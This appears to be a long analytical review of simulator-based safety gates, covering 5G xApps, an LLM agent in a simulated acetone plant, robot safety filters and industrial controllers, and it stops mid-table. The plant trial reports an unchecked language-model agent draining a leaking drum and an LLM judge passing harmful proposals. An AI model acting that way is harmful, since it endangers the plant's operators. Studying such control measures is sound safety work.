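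*OpenTwin* supervises xApps, small control programs that outside companies write for mobile networks. An xApp might save energy by switching off a quiet radio cell and moving its phones to a neighbouring cell, which could then become overloaded. In most tests, an action counted as unsafe if it pushed a cell's load above 50% or a phone's signal quality below a set minimum.

The team built the twin from the network's measurements. They ran a conventional network simulator 300 times with known settings and trained a model to infer settings from measurements. A search then tries variations of the inferred settings in about 20 further simulations and keeps the set that best reproduces the real measurements. Even the best settings don't reproduce them exactly, so two filters correct the twin's output after every new measurement. One adapts gradually and the other reacts quickly to sudden changes,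 and the twin gives more weight to whichever has recently been more accurate.

Across seven network sizes, the median error ranged from 14.4% to 34.9% before this correction and from 2.7% to 6.5% after it. At five of the seven sizes, the corrected twin was at least as close to the network as two runs of the simulator with different random seeds were to each other. But the filters receive a new measurement before every prediction, so these figures measure how well the twin tracks the network, not how well it predicts the effect of an untried action.

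### A better fit with worse settings

As the search brought the simulated measurements closer to the real ones, about four of the eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values and the others moved away. Many combinations of settings produce the same measurements, so a good match doesn't identify the right combination.

The size of a cell's data buffer is an example. The buffers were never close to full in the tests, so almost any size would have produced the same measurements, and the inferred size was typically wrong by more than 100%. A twin with the wrong buffer size could match every earlier measurement and still mispredict the result of an action that sends enough extra traffic to the cell to fill the buffer. The filters make such errors harder to notice because they remove the visible discrepancy without correcting its cause.

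The network also changes, so a detector watches for signs that the twin no longer matches it. For each measurement, the detector calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the twin's error exceeds its normal level. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it each time by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

where δ is the size of drift it is looking for. With δ = 1, a normal error (z = 0) multiplies the total by 0.61, while an error two standard deviations too large multiplies it by 4.5. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000, which would take five such large errors in a row. The real detector averages several totals with different values of δ, because nobody knows in advance how large the drift will be.

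This works like the betting tests for robot policies. As long as the network hasn't changed and very large errors are rare, the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often the operator looks at it. An ordinary statistical test doesn't have this guarantee, and in simulations without drift, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, one applied after every measurement raised a false alarm in 51% of runs, while the detector did so in 2.3%. After an alarm, OpenTwin infers the settings again, restarts the simulator and resets the filters.

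The team changed the traffic during eight runs on a complete 5G software stack with an emulated radio channel. The detector caught five of the changes within one measurement, along with a traffic generator that had failed by accident. It raised no alarm for the other three because one happened while the twin was already resynchronising and the filters absorbed the other two. But the detector compares the twin only with what the network is doing now. If the water loop's backup pump seized while the main pump was running, the twin would still match every temperature, and the gate would keep approving actions that rely on the backup.

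### A few formulas screen the actions

OpenTwin approves actions using a simple forward model and never runs them in the detailed simulator, which needs about two minutes to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. An xApp has to act within a second, and the forward model checks an action in a few millionths of a second. If an action moves no traffic, the model predicts no change. If an action switches off a busy cell, the model moves the cell's traffic to the least-loaded neighbour, increases that traffic by a fixed factor because the transferred phones need a slower, more robust signal, and lowers those phones' signal quality by a fixed amount.

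The gate then adds the adaptive margin around this prediction and approves the action only if the whole range is safe. The guarantee holds no matter how crude the forward model is, but a cruder model leads to more rejections. The trial is only weak evidence about gates that run a full learned simulator for every action. Also, the low error of the corrected twin does not measure the error of the predictions the gate uses to approve or block actions.

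The true outcome fell inside the predicted range in 84.3% of decisions when the simulated network drifted and in 85.2% when its traffic came in bursts, against a target of 90%. These runs lasted only 27 to 35 decisions, so the margin could widen by at most 1.75 percentage points, but the errors after the change required a margin of 3.5 to 9.6 points. The long-run bound on misses gives no protection over so few decisions, because its extra term is far above 100%. The team attributes the shortfall to the short runs, which is fair, but an operator needs the gate most in the first minutes after something changes.

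### Why 0.16% and 7.7% can both be right

The paper's most impressive figure is a false-approval rate of 0.16% in the worst drift scenario, with a permitted rate of 5%. In a separate set of 210 drifting runs, with a permitted rate of 30%, 92.3% of approved actions were safe and 7.7% were unsafe.

The lower figure is a joint rate, meaning a share of all decisions. An operator needs the conditional rate, which is 7.7%. If a gate approved an action in only 2% of its decisions, a joint rate of 0.16% would mean that 8% of its approvals were unsafe.

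The permitted rates also differ, and the margin is narrower at 30%. In the looser test, the gate approved 26.5% of the actions that a safe controller proposed. If it approved the same share of all proposals, and 7.7% of those approvals were false, false approvals would make up about 2% of proposals (7.7% × 26.5%). That is less than a tenth of the permitted 30%, which is consistent with the paper's claim that false approvals stayed an order of magnitude below every permitted rate.

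In the looser test, the gate also approved only 47% of the actions that would have been safe and captured 40% of the energy savings that a gate with perfect foresight would have achieved. It did discriminate between safe and unsafe proposals, since it approved only 1.9% of those from a controller that the team had designed to be unsafe. The paper concludes that the gate fails by refusing safe actions rather than by admitting unsafe ones. Most of its errors were refusals of safe actions, but the 7.7% shows that it also admitted unsafe ones.

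### Running the refused actions

The team also ran actions that the gate had refused, which few plant owners could allow. It connected a real base station to a commercial 5G modem through an attenuator, a device that weakens the signal by a chosen number of decibels. The data rate had to stay above 30 megabits per second. With a margin of 11%, the gate approved every step up to 30 decibels and refused steps of 35 and 40.

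With the gate bypassed, the 40-decibel step broke the limit. The 35-decibel step stayed just above it, so that refusal was a false rejection, caused by a prediction that was too low by about the width of the margin. No approved step broke the limit. The test was possible because a failed laboratory link harms nobody. It covers only one link and a handful of steps, but it shows both kinds of outcome on real hardware, including false rejections, which can't be identified from ordinary operating records.

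The hardware work also showed that an approved action may never reach the equipment. In the base-station software that the team tested, every handler for a certain class of control commands reported success without changing anything. A gate that relies on such a report will compare the predicted result of an action with what happened without it, and then adjust its margin to a meaningless error. OpenTwin therefore confirms each action at the scheduler, the part of the base station that divides radio capacity among phones. In the water loop, the equivalent would be to measure the heater's current instead of relying on a message that its power has changed.

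### A perfect twin for a chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking an action on one simulated plant, in which a reactor and a distillation column produce acetone. Their 20 scenarios contain one to three faults each, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. A language model proposes up to three commands at a time, for example to start a spare pump or reduce the feed, and may revise a rejected proposal three times. The checks were:

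- **Unchecked:** every command that the control interface accepts runs.
- **Judge:** a second call to the same language model reviews the proposal.
- **Twin:** a copy of the plant simulates the next 30 minutes. If no proposal restores normal operation, the best one runs, provided that its predicted result is better than doing nothing.
- **Rules:** fixed checks require the proposal to cite real measurements, name the hazard, and respect the agent's authority and the plant's written procedures. They predict nothing.
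- **Rules and projection:** the same rules apply, and a 30-minute simulation must show that the action neither crosses a protective limit nor comes much closer to one than doing nothing would.

Eleven simulated safety interlocks stayed active throughout, and the agent couldn't override them. Most plant stops in the results are therefore protective shutdowns, so the trial measured lost production more than danger. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With one, it stopped in the following number:

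| Protocol and language model | Unchecked | Judge | Twin | Rules | Rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: GPT-5 nano | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Second: GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Second: Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Second: Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Second: Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Under the first protocol, the agent could act every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. Under the second, it normally made one decision per fault and acted again only if a serious new alarm or pump failure occurred. Fault diagnosis and the feedback on rejected proposals also changed, so the difference in results between the protocols can't be attributed to any one change.

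In the first protocol, the unchecked agent lowered the target liquid level of a leaking drum. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped after 23 minutes instead of 46. The twin configuration reduced the feed and the demand for liquid from the drum, so enough liquid remained until the leak ended. The language-model judge did worse than no check. It passed some harmful proposals and rejected others that might have helped. It was the same model as the proposer, so it may well have made the same mistakes.

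Under the second protocol, the twin made almost no difference. Three of the four models had seven stops with or without it, and the fourth had 12 with it and 13 without. Fewer decisions may have left fewer mistakes to catch. A gate also can't supply a good action if the agent proposes none. In four of the scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, no single permitted action that Vyas and Mercangöz examined would have kept the plant within its limits, so even a perfect gate probably couldn't have done much better than five stops.

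### What the comparison leaves out

The twin in this trial was an exact model of the plant and started from the plant's true internal state, including any active fault. A real twin would have to estimate that state from sensors and diagnose any fault. The plant's own diagnostic program ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. If the drum leaks and the program diagnoses a condenser fault, a twin relying on that diagnosis would simulate the proposed action on a plant with a sound drum and a bad condenser. The trial's results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what this type of twin could achieve with this decision rule than to a forecast for a real plant.

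The plant's clock also stopped during each decision. With Mistral 7B and the twin, a decision took 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) on average. If one particular pump fails and nobody acts, the plant stops after 6.9 minutes, so in real time the decision would often have come too late. Much of the delay came from running the language model on modest local hardware. With GPT-5 nano, however, simulation took most of the time, accounting for 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions under the second protocol. *Darpan*, the twin framework that rechecks an action just before it runs, can reject an outdated action in about 2 milliseconds, but it checks only whether the action is still possible, not whether its consequences are still acceptable.

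Each configuration ran only once per scenario, so small differences may be luck. The drop from nine stops to five under the first protocol means that outcomes differed in at least four scenarios. Even if the twin prevented four stops and caused none, all four differences would favour it by chance one time in 16. Differences of one or two stops, such as the one between the rules with and without projection, are even weaker evidence.

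The 30-minute horizon is short for this plant. With no agent and a fault that persists, the plant stops in four of the scenarios, between 81 and 198 minutes into the run. The first fault begins at minute 10, so a rollout that starts soon after it ends long before any of those stops. In one of these scenarios, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, and both the unchecked agent and the judged agent kept adjusting the feed and the pressure. In both runs the plant stopped after about four hours, when the vent had already recovered, because a drum further down the line had run almost dry. A single 30-minute check at the start could have approved the first steps towards that stop.

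The twin configuration kept the plant running in this scenario. It simulated every new proposal from the plant's true state, so it could react as the drum level changed. It also checked whether the disturbed variables returned to normal, which is a stricter test than avoiding a shutdown within 30 minutes. Frequent checks can therefore compensate for a short horizon if the damage builds slowly enough to be reversed, as it did here.

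### Rules that predict nothing

The rule-based checks did as well as the twin under the first protocol and took 42 seconds per decision instead of 167. They also produced the largest improvement in the trial, cutting Llama 3.2 3B's stops from 13 to seven. These results are surprising at first, because the rules can't check whether an action will work.

The Llama model's behaviour suggests that part of the benefit credited to the gate may have come from better proposals. When one pump failed and a spare was available, the unchecked agent did nothing in any of the four scenarios, so there was no harmful action to block. With the rules in place, it started the spare within two and a half minutes. The rules require a structured record of the evidence, the hazard and the steps of the procedure, and filling in that record probably led the model to a usable command. Vyas and Mercangöz note that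 the experiment can't separate the effect of better proposals from that of blocking, because the configurations also differed in how the agent planned.

In a separate test, the rules stopped only 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals. They caught attempts to bypass an interlock, to open an emergency vent without evidence of high pressure, and to skip steps in a procedure, but a proposal can meet all of these requirements and still drain a leaking drum.

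The two kinds of check catch different errors, so the obvious design uses both. The earlier tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends applying them in stages when a recovery first changes the operating mode and then adjusts targets within it. A check of the plant's structure covers the mode change, and a simulation covers the new targets. Structural checks take almost no time, so the agent can have many attempts, while simulations are slow and allow only a few. The tutorial also recommends telling the agent which limit a rejected action would break, by how much and on which equipment, because an agent that receives only "rejected" will waste its remaining attempts. For slow actions, such as a gradual change in temperature, it recommends comparing live measurements with the approved prediction until the action is complete.

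In the trial, adding a projection to the rules did not help overall. It led to more stops in three of the five comparisons, fewer in one and the same number in the other. One possible reason is that when the projection rejects every attempt, the fallback is to run no new command, whereas the twin configuration can still choose the least bad option. In 18 of these scenarios, running no new command during a fault ended in a stop.

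### Filters that replace an unsafe robot action

Robot safety filters solve the fallback problem by learning a replacement action along with the check. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for hazards that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Its world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how each action changes it. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the image shows a failure.

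By the time a spill is visible, it is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore learns a second quantity, the value V(z), which satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. In words, V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does its best to avoid failure. A negative value means that no sequence of actions can prevent the failure. In the water loop, ℓ could be 80 minus the temperature. Suppose that the water is at 75°C but the heater's metal holds so much heat that the water will reach 81°C even with the heater off. The margin ℓ is then 5, but V is −1.

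At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the robot performs the action with the highest predicted value. The check needs no fixed horizon, because V already summarises everything that could follow. But the filter has to learn V inside the world model. In a test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues limited each imagined rollout to 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, because longer ones drifted too far from the data. Beyond that limit, the filter relies on its own estimate of V at the end of the rollout.

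In simulation, the filter identified unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, on which 1 is perfect). It reduced failures by 63.6% compared with a controller trained by imitation and run without a filter.

The team then tried the filter on a real Franka robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. A person steering the arm by remote control could grasp and move the bag freely, and the filter corrected movements that would have spilled its contents. It made a poor learned controller safer without hindering a good one, and it still worked with bags of other colours and a different background. Nakamura and colleagues call the remote-control tests qualitative, so these tests show that the method can work on hardware but don't establish a failure rate. They also state that the robot avoids failure only as its world model represents it.

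### When the world model imagines an escape

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this limit in a small example. A simulated car has to avoid two forbidden regions, one of which it never enters in the world model's training data. When the model simulates driving into that region, it predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless. Its replacement actions can't be trusted there either, because it learned them from the same predictions.

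Their remedy, UNISafe, treats ignorance as another kind of failure. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty u. The measure that Seo and colleagues use leaves out the part of the spread that each network attributes to random noise, so an unpredictable but familiar movement doesn't count as unknown territory. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

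where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. The filter then learns V from this margin in the same way as before. It can therefore turn the robot away while the model is still reliable, instead of raising an alarm once the robot is already in an unfamiliar state. This is the main advantage over a gate that merely rejects an action when several simulators disagree.

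It is important that the networks judge the step from one state to the next, and not just the predicted state, because in the car example the predicted destination looks ordinary and only the jump to it is strange.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, calibrating on familiar situations because truly unfamiliar ones are by definition missing from the data. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter treats a familiar step as unknown, but not how often it treats an unknown step as familiar. If all the networks make the same mistake, u stays low and the filter approves the action.

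The filter was tested on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on hardware. In one, a person steered a Franka arm in a game of Jenga, a demanding test because most of the ways the tower can fall never appear in the training data. The paper reports that the filter detected potential hazards early and steered the arm back to familiar, safe movements. However, a block tower gives the filter more time and more ways to avoid failure than many industrial faults would.

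With the filter in *AnySafe* (2025), a user can change the safety rule while the robot is running by supplying an image of the condition to avoid. This doesn't require training a new filter, but the predictions still come from the same kind of world model that earlier filters used.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines how the compression itself limits a filter, which can distinguish only what the latent state retains. Suppose that a half-open bag and a fully open one produce the same latent state, and that a fast lift is safe only with the first. The filter then has to block the fast lift for both bags or allow it for both. If it blocks both, it is more conservative than the task requires, and further training on the same latent states will not help. The paper compares three remedies, which differ in where examples of safe and unsafe states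 enter the system. Developers can use these examples to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, include them in the world model's own training, or add a separate encoder that learns only from them.

### Letting a simulator choose the real tests

Researchers can also use a simulator to decide which experiments are safe enough to run on real equipment. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) does this for a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives off forwards. The learned controller had a reported success rate of 90.11%, but it had been developed using only dry asphalt and one starting condition.

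The 1,152 trials ran in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, and varied the weather, the waiting time before the manoeuvre and the two thresholds at which the controller switches between phases. The car completed the turn to within 10° in 18.7% of trials. It passed the full acceptance test in 16.9%, which also required it to have stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed back control.

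The fall from 90% to 17% shows that a success rate can drop sharply outside the conditions that produced it, but the 17% isn't an estimate of reliability on the road. The grid included threshold settings that a developer would never choose. Half of the combinations failed every time, and the best one succeeded in 56% of trials. All the trials that began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road also failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension.

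The results also depended on the success criterion. By the test software's score, one combination of thresholds did best, with 54% success. But no trial with that combination passed the stricter test, because the car typically stopped turning at 158° and drifted the rest of the way after the controller had finished.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then used the simulation to guide two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper at about 6 metres per second. The car turned through 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the tolerance. But peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times as high in simulation as on the real car, while the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as far. The simulated car's higher speed can't explain both errors, because a stronger sideways force should make a car roll more. The simulated suspension seems too stiff. A gate could reasonably use this simulator to predict the car's final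 heading, at least at low speed. If it used the simulated roll angle to prevent rollovers, however, it would approve turns that could tip the real car over.

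## What operating plants rely on

In the trials on a mobile network, a simulated chemical plant and robot arms, a simulator's prediction decided whether an action ran. Operating plants rarely give a simulator that job. Their engineers use it earlier, to train a controller or to test it before release. Once the controller is live, they depend on operators and existing safety equipment. Four industrial cases follow this pattern:

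| Installation | Simulator | What engineers used it for | What could still stop a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coal-fired power stations, China | Neural network fitted to plant logs | Training the controller | Operators, who made every adjustment |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Type not stated | Training and testing before release | The plant's own safety and interlock functions |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant, Japan | Plant model, type not stated | Training the controller | Operators, safety instrumentation and the conventional controls |
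| Evonik's C4 plants, Germany and Belgium | AI models fitted to a physics simulation | Recommending operating conditions | Operators, who review the recommendations |

None of these reports describes a learned simulator as the only safeguard, and the same is true of two reports from experimental fusion reactors. The fusion reports give more detail on how learned models compare with the equipment.

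### A boiler simulator that trains but doesn't judge

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2022) describes a controller that recommends settings for coal-fired boilers. The researchers estimate that raising the efficiency of a 600-megawatt unit by half a percentage point saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. They couldn't let a learning controller experiment on a boiler, so they fitted a simulator to one or two years of logs. They left out older data because the equipment had since changed. The simulator predicts 100 to 170 measurements from 30 to 50 actions, in steps of 20 to 30 seconds. Its three blocks follow the process from the coal mills to the burner and the steam circuit, and this structure partly makes up for missing measurements in places too hot for sensors.

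Zhan and colleagues did not fully trust this simulator, so their training procedure makes two checks on every simulated step:

1. It adds small random disturbances to the simulator's input and measures how much the output varies. If the variation exceeds a threshold, training ignores the step.
2. A second network estimates how common the combination of state and action is in the logs. If the combination is too rare, the controller earns less reward for it.

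The reduced reward is r / (1 + κ(l − p)), where r is the original reward, p is the estimated density of such data, l is the threshold and κ is the severity of the penalty. When κ(l − p) equals 1, the reward halves. The controller can still learn from unfamiliar situations, but the smaller reward gives it less incentive to enter them.

This is a sensible way to train on an imperfect model, but neither check would be a good basis for approving or blocking actions. A simulator that always predicts 70°C would pass the sensitivity check everywhere because it doesn't react to disturbances. A boiler state in which small differences actually grow could fail the check even if the prediction were right, and the controller would then learn less about the states that are hardest to control.

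The density penalty also lowers only the reward. Limits on load, pressure and temperature enter training as separate costs, whose expected total must stay below a set level. The penalty does not change the predicted cost of a step from an unfamiliar region, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that the furnace pressure will stay within its limit, training uses that prediction uncorrected.

The published comparison with plant data is hard to use. The conference paper gives the simulator a root-mean-square error of 0.000654 and a mean absolute error of 0.00155, without units or a prediction horizon. These figures can't both be right, because a root-mean-square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error for the same set of errors. Zhan's 2021 preprint of *DeepThermal* has the same root-mean-square error but a mean absolute error ten times as large. The preprint's figures would be possible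 if the column labelled root-mean-square error actually held mean squared errors, which would make the true root-mean-square error about 0.026. Even that would be an average over more than a hundred variables, most of them unrelated to any particular limit. According to the preprint, the simulator learned to predict ten steps at a time, or about three to five minutes.

The tests on real boilers mostly lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and operators changed the settings by hand as the controller recommended. At the Nanning power station, efficiency rose by up to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three loads. At Langfang, the gains were 0.51 to 0.65 points. These are the developers' own figures, and they compare the best value during a test with the value at its start. Efficiency fluctuates, so the best value in an hour would normally be higher than the starting value even if nobody changed the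 settings. Some of the improvement is probably real, because other measures of combustion also improved. In one Langfang test, for example, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C. Alternating periods with and without the recommendations would have given a fairer estimate.

The simulator isn't used once the controller is in service. The controller reads live measurements, a screen shows its recommended settings beside the current ones, and an operator decides whether to apply the recommended settings. The preprint states that the system kept operation safe at all four power stations, but it doesn't report how many recommendations operators rejected.

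The screen's colours could even make the operator a weaker check. Red marks a current setting that is far from the recommended one, and according to the preprint, the operator should adjust it. A bizarre recommendation therefore looks like a large mistake by the operator, even though it is the kind most likely to come from a simulator error. The preprint lists unsolved problems, including how to measure a simulator's uncertainty on unfamiliar data and how to enforce strict safety limits.

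### Learned controllers that move the valves

At the Fadhili gas plant, learned controllers act without an operator's approval. The supplier, Yokogawa (2025), announced in October 2025 that several AI agents were controlling the unit that uses a solvent called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. The company first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions, and extended their control section by section in three phases. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade report, adds that the interlocks stayed fully intact. These automatic protections act when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the controller commands.

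The simulator at Fadhili therefore helped to approve whole controllers before release, not single actions during operation. The reliability of that approval depends on how closely the simulator matched the plant. Engineer Live calls the simulator "high-fidelity", but neither account gives a prediction error or says whether engineers built it from physical equations or fitted it to data. Without these details, Fadhili can't count as evidence for learned simulators.

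Yokogawa reported initial results of a 10 to 15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions, while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The Aramco executive quoted in the announcement praises the collaboration but doesn't mention these figures. The drop in interventions is ambiguous evidence of safety, because the process may have become steadier or the operators may have stopped second-guessing the agents.

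Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* gives a fuller account of the same algorithm, used at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan to control a distillation column for butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid level steady. The team trained an agent on a model of the plant, then had operators type its proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. After that, the agent controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. A revised version followed that April and is now in routine use. Yokogawa reports a 40% reduction in steam use.

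The plant's staff told Yokogawa that they had not been worried, because the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they could stop the agent and return to normal control at any time. But during the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Those calls are the closest thing to a record of near misses in any of the industrial reports, but Yokogawa doesn't say what the valves were doing, whether anyone stopped the agent, or what the simulator had predicted in the same situation. An operator can't tell by watching the valve whether an unexpected move is a clever solution or the result of a simulator error.

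### A fast copy of a slow simulation

Evonik, a German chemical company, processes C4 hydrocarbons (molecules with four carbon atoms) at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. According to Evonik's article of November 2026, engineers built a physics-based simulation of the process and validated it against operating data. Its calculations take hours, which is too slow for an operator. The engineers therefore simulated more than a million scenarios in advance and trained AI models to reproduce the results, so a recommendation now takes seconds.

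Engineers can vary each input of a simulation independently, so the fast model trained on it can learn each input's effect, even in conditions the plant has never operated in. This avoids the confounding that spoiled Ali and colleagues' hotel simulator.

The fast model inherits every error in the physics simulation. Its error on the plant can be as large as its error relative to the simulation plus the simulation's error relative to the plant. More simulated scenarios can reduce only the first of these. If residue builds up in a column and the simulation assumes a clean one, the fast model can match the simulation perfectly and still be wrong about the column. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, repeats Evonik's statement that the models agree closely with operating data, but gives no error figure.

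The reported savings are in a process that separates 1-butene from similar molecules. Daily steam consumption has fallen by an average of 6% since operators got a dashboard with the model's recommendations in late 2024, according to Chemical Processing's summary of a journal paper by Evonik's researchers. Evonik's article also gives about 6%, but for specific consumption, which normally means steam per ton of product. The two measures can differ because daily consumption also falls when a plant produces less. Evonik also claims a cut of more than 8.8% in carbon dioxide emissions. All these figures come from the company, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the dashboard's effect from that of other changes.

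Part of the saving comes from running closer to a limit. Evonik says that such plants often keep a margin on product quality, which uses extra energy, and that the models help find a balance between quality and energy use. As the margin shrinks, the same model error becomes more likely to spoil the product. That risk is tolerable when the limit is on purity, but running closer to a pressure limit would be much more dangerous.

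An operator currently makes the final decision, but Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the model's results to the control system. The record so far reflects both the model's recommendations and the operators' decisions, so before removing operator review, the company would need to know how often operators changed or ignored a recommendation, and why.

Evonik is testing models fitted to plant data at a plant in Singapore, in a pilot with the software supplier Imubit (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). The trial is open-loop, so operators and engineers receive advice only. The companies will set performance baselines during the trial. Any later deployment must wait for a review of the results and comply with Evonik's safety procedures.

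### Learned models of a fusion plasma

A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Some of the plasma's behaviour is hard to derive from physics, and experiments are short and expensive, so researchers have a strong reason to train simulators on data from past experiments.

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, did this for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Their controller adjusts how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. They fitted an ensemble of 25 neural networks to about 18,000 past experiments, each with about four seconds of data in 20-millisecond steps. During training, each simulated experiment used one network chosen at random, so the controller had to work with all of them. To test the controller, they averaged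 all the networks' predictions at every step, which was the most accurate method on their test data.

The same networks were therefore used to train and test the controller. In this test, a standard algorithm with no penalty for uncertain predictions tracked the target best, with an error of 29.5, compared with 33.0 and 84.6 for two methods that penalise uncertainty. Sonker and colleagues conclude that such penalties made the controllers too cautious. They may be right, though a test inside the same networks can show how caution worsens tracking but not its main benefit, which is protection where all 25 networks are wrong about the real plasma.

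The team knew in advance that the networks had learned from carefully reconstructed plasma measurements, which aren't available during an experiment, and that the controller would have to use noisier estimates. Training the networks on the noisy estimates didn't work well, so the team instead added random noise to the controller's inputs and increased it until performance in the learned test environment began to fall.

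Sonker and colleagues then ran the controller on DIII-D and report promising results. They based the trial on a past experiment with stable, well-understood conditions, which kept the controller near familiar states. They kept their simulator out of the control loop because planning methods that simulate hundreds or thousands of trajectories at every step are too slow for a tokamak. A gate might need to simulate only one trajectory per proposal, but it would still have to finish within 20 milliseconds.

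EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, provides a rare published example of a controller that did well in a learned simulator and badly on the machine. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned model tracked a rollout for 1,314 steps and that a controller stayed within tolerance in simulation. But when a learned controller took over from a conventional one 1.6 seconds into a real experiment, the plasma drifted away from its target. The paper presents this as the motivation for the study, not as a controlled test, so the cause has not been established. The machine has voltage and current limits, interlocks and a conventional controller to fall back on, none of which depends on the learned model being right.

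For their controlled comparison, Shi and colleagues replaced the tokamak with a physics-based solver. They had calibrated it to one real experiment, and it reproduced the main trends but not every detail. They collected four sets of data from the solver, fitted simulators to each, trained a controller in the best-supplied simulator of each set, and ran the four controllers in the solver under six conditions:

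| What varied in the training data | Simulator's prediction error | Conditions completed | Average share of the run reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither physics nor target current | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5 |
| Physical parameters | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0 |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7 |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5 |

Among the three controllers that completed five conditions, the one from the most accurate simulator failed earliest. It got through 43% of its failed run, compared with 68% and 94% for the other two. Halving the prediction error did not lead to a longer run, but each figure comes from a single failed run, so the order may be due to chance.

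Another result from the same study should worry the owner of a plant with years of steady records. With the least varied data, going from 500 to 5,000 training runs cut the simulator's error in familiar conditions from 0.345 to 0.135 but raised it in unfamiliar conditions from 0.960 to 1.060. An engineer who checked only held-out records from normal operation would have seen only the improvement.

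Adding noise during training, a common way to make a controller more robust, didn't help either. Controllers trained with random disturbances to their actions completed 5 of 24 runs, while those trained without them completed 19. The DIII-D team had added noise to the measurements instead and chose the amount by testing in its learned simulator, so only tests on the real machine could show whether that noise helped.

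### What a successful deployment leaves out

Lower steam use shows that a controller is useful on average, but a gate has to catch rare failures. The plant reports don't count those failures or give figures for how many proposals the controller made, how many an operator rejected, how often an interlock acted or how close the plant came to a limit.

Without those counts, a good result could mean that the controller proposed nothing dangerous, that the operators ignored its bad proposals, or that an interlock stopped them. In the boiler tests, the developers credited the result to the controller, but an operator could have improved it by closing an air valve less than the controller recommended.

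A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If days are independent, then by the counting rule for clean trials, 35 days without a harmful event are consistent with a rate of up to 8% per day. A full year without one is consistent with up to about three a year. These limits apply to the plant with its operators and interlocks in place, so they don't bound the rate at which a simulator alone would have approved harmful actions.

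Companies also choose which projects to announce. A supplier is unlikely to publicize an agent that operators soon switched off, so the published cases are probably better than average. Problems like the drifting plasma are more likely to appear in research papers than in vendors' case studies.

Plants could publish much better evidence with little extra work, since their control systems usually log interlock trips and operators' changes already. For every trip under a learned controller, engineers could start the simulator from the plant's state a few minutes earlier, give it the actions that ran, and check whether it predicts the trip. Each trip it misses is a false approval that the interlock kept from causing harm. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence of whether the simulator works as a gate than years of energy savings.

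## The risk left when the simulator is the only gate

In the industrial reports, operators, interlocks or both backed up the learned controllers. If a plant owner removes these safeguards, every false approval becomes a harmful event. Validation can make false approvals rarer, but only in the conditions engineers tested. An owner who wants to rely on the simulator alone has to work out how a simulator that did well in its tests could still approve a harmful action, and how often.

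### Six routes past the gate

| Route | Example in the water loop | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error near the limit | The simulator predicts a peak of 77.5°C, but the water reaches 80.5°C | A wider margin, or a switch that cuts the heater at 78°C |
| Wrong starting state | The temperature sensor reads 5°C too low, so every rollout starts too cold | A second sensor of a different type |
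| A fault the model never saw | A valve sticks half closed for the first time | An interlock that acts on temperature, whatever the cause |
| Harm after the horizon | The water peaks at minute 75 of a plan that the gate simulated for 60 minutes | A rule that every plan must end in a safe state |
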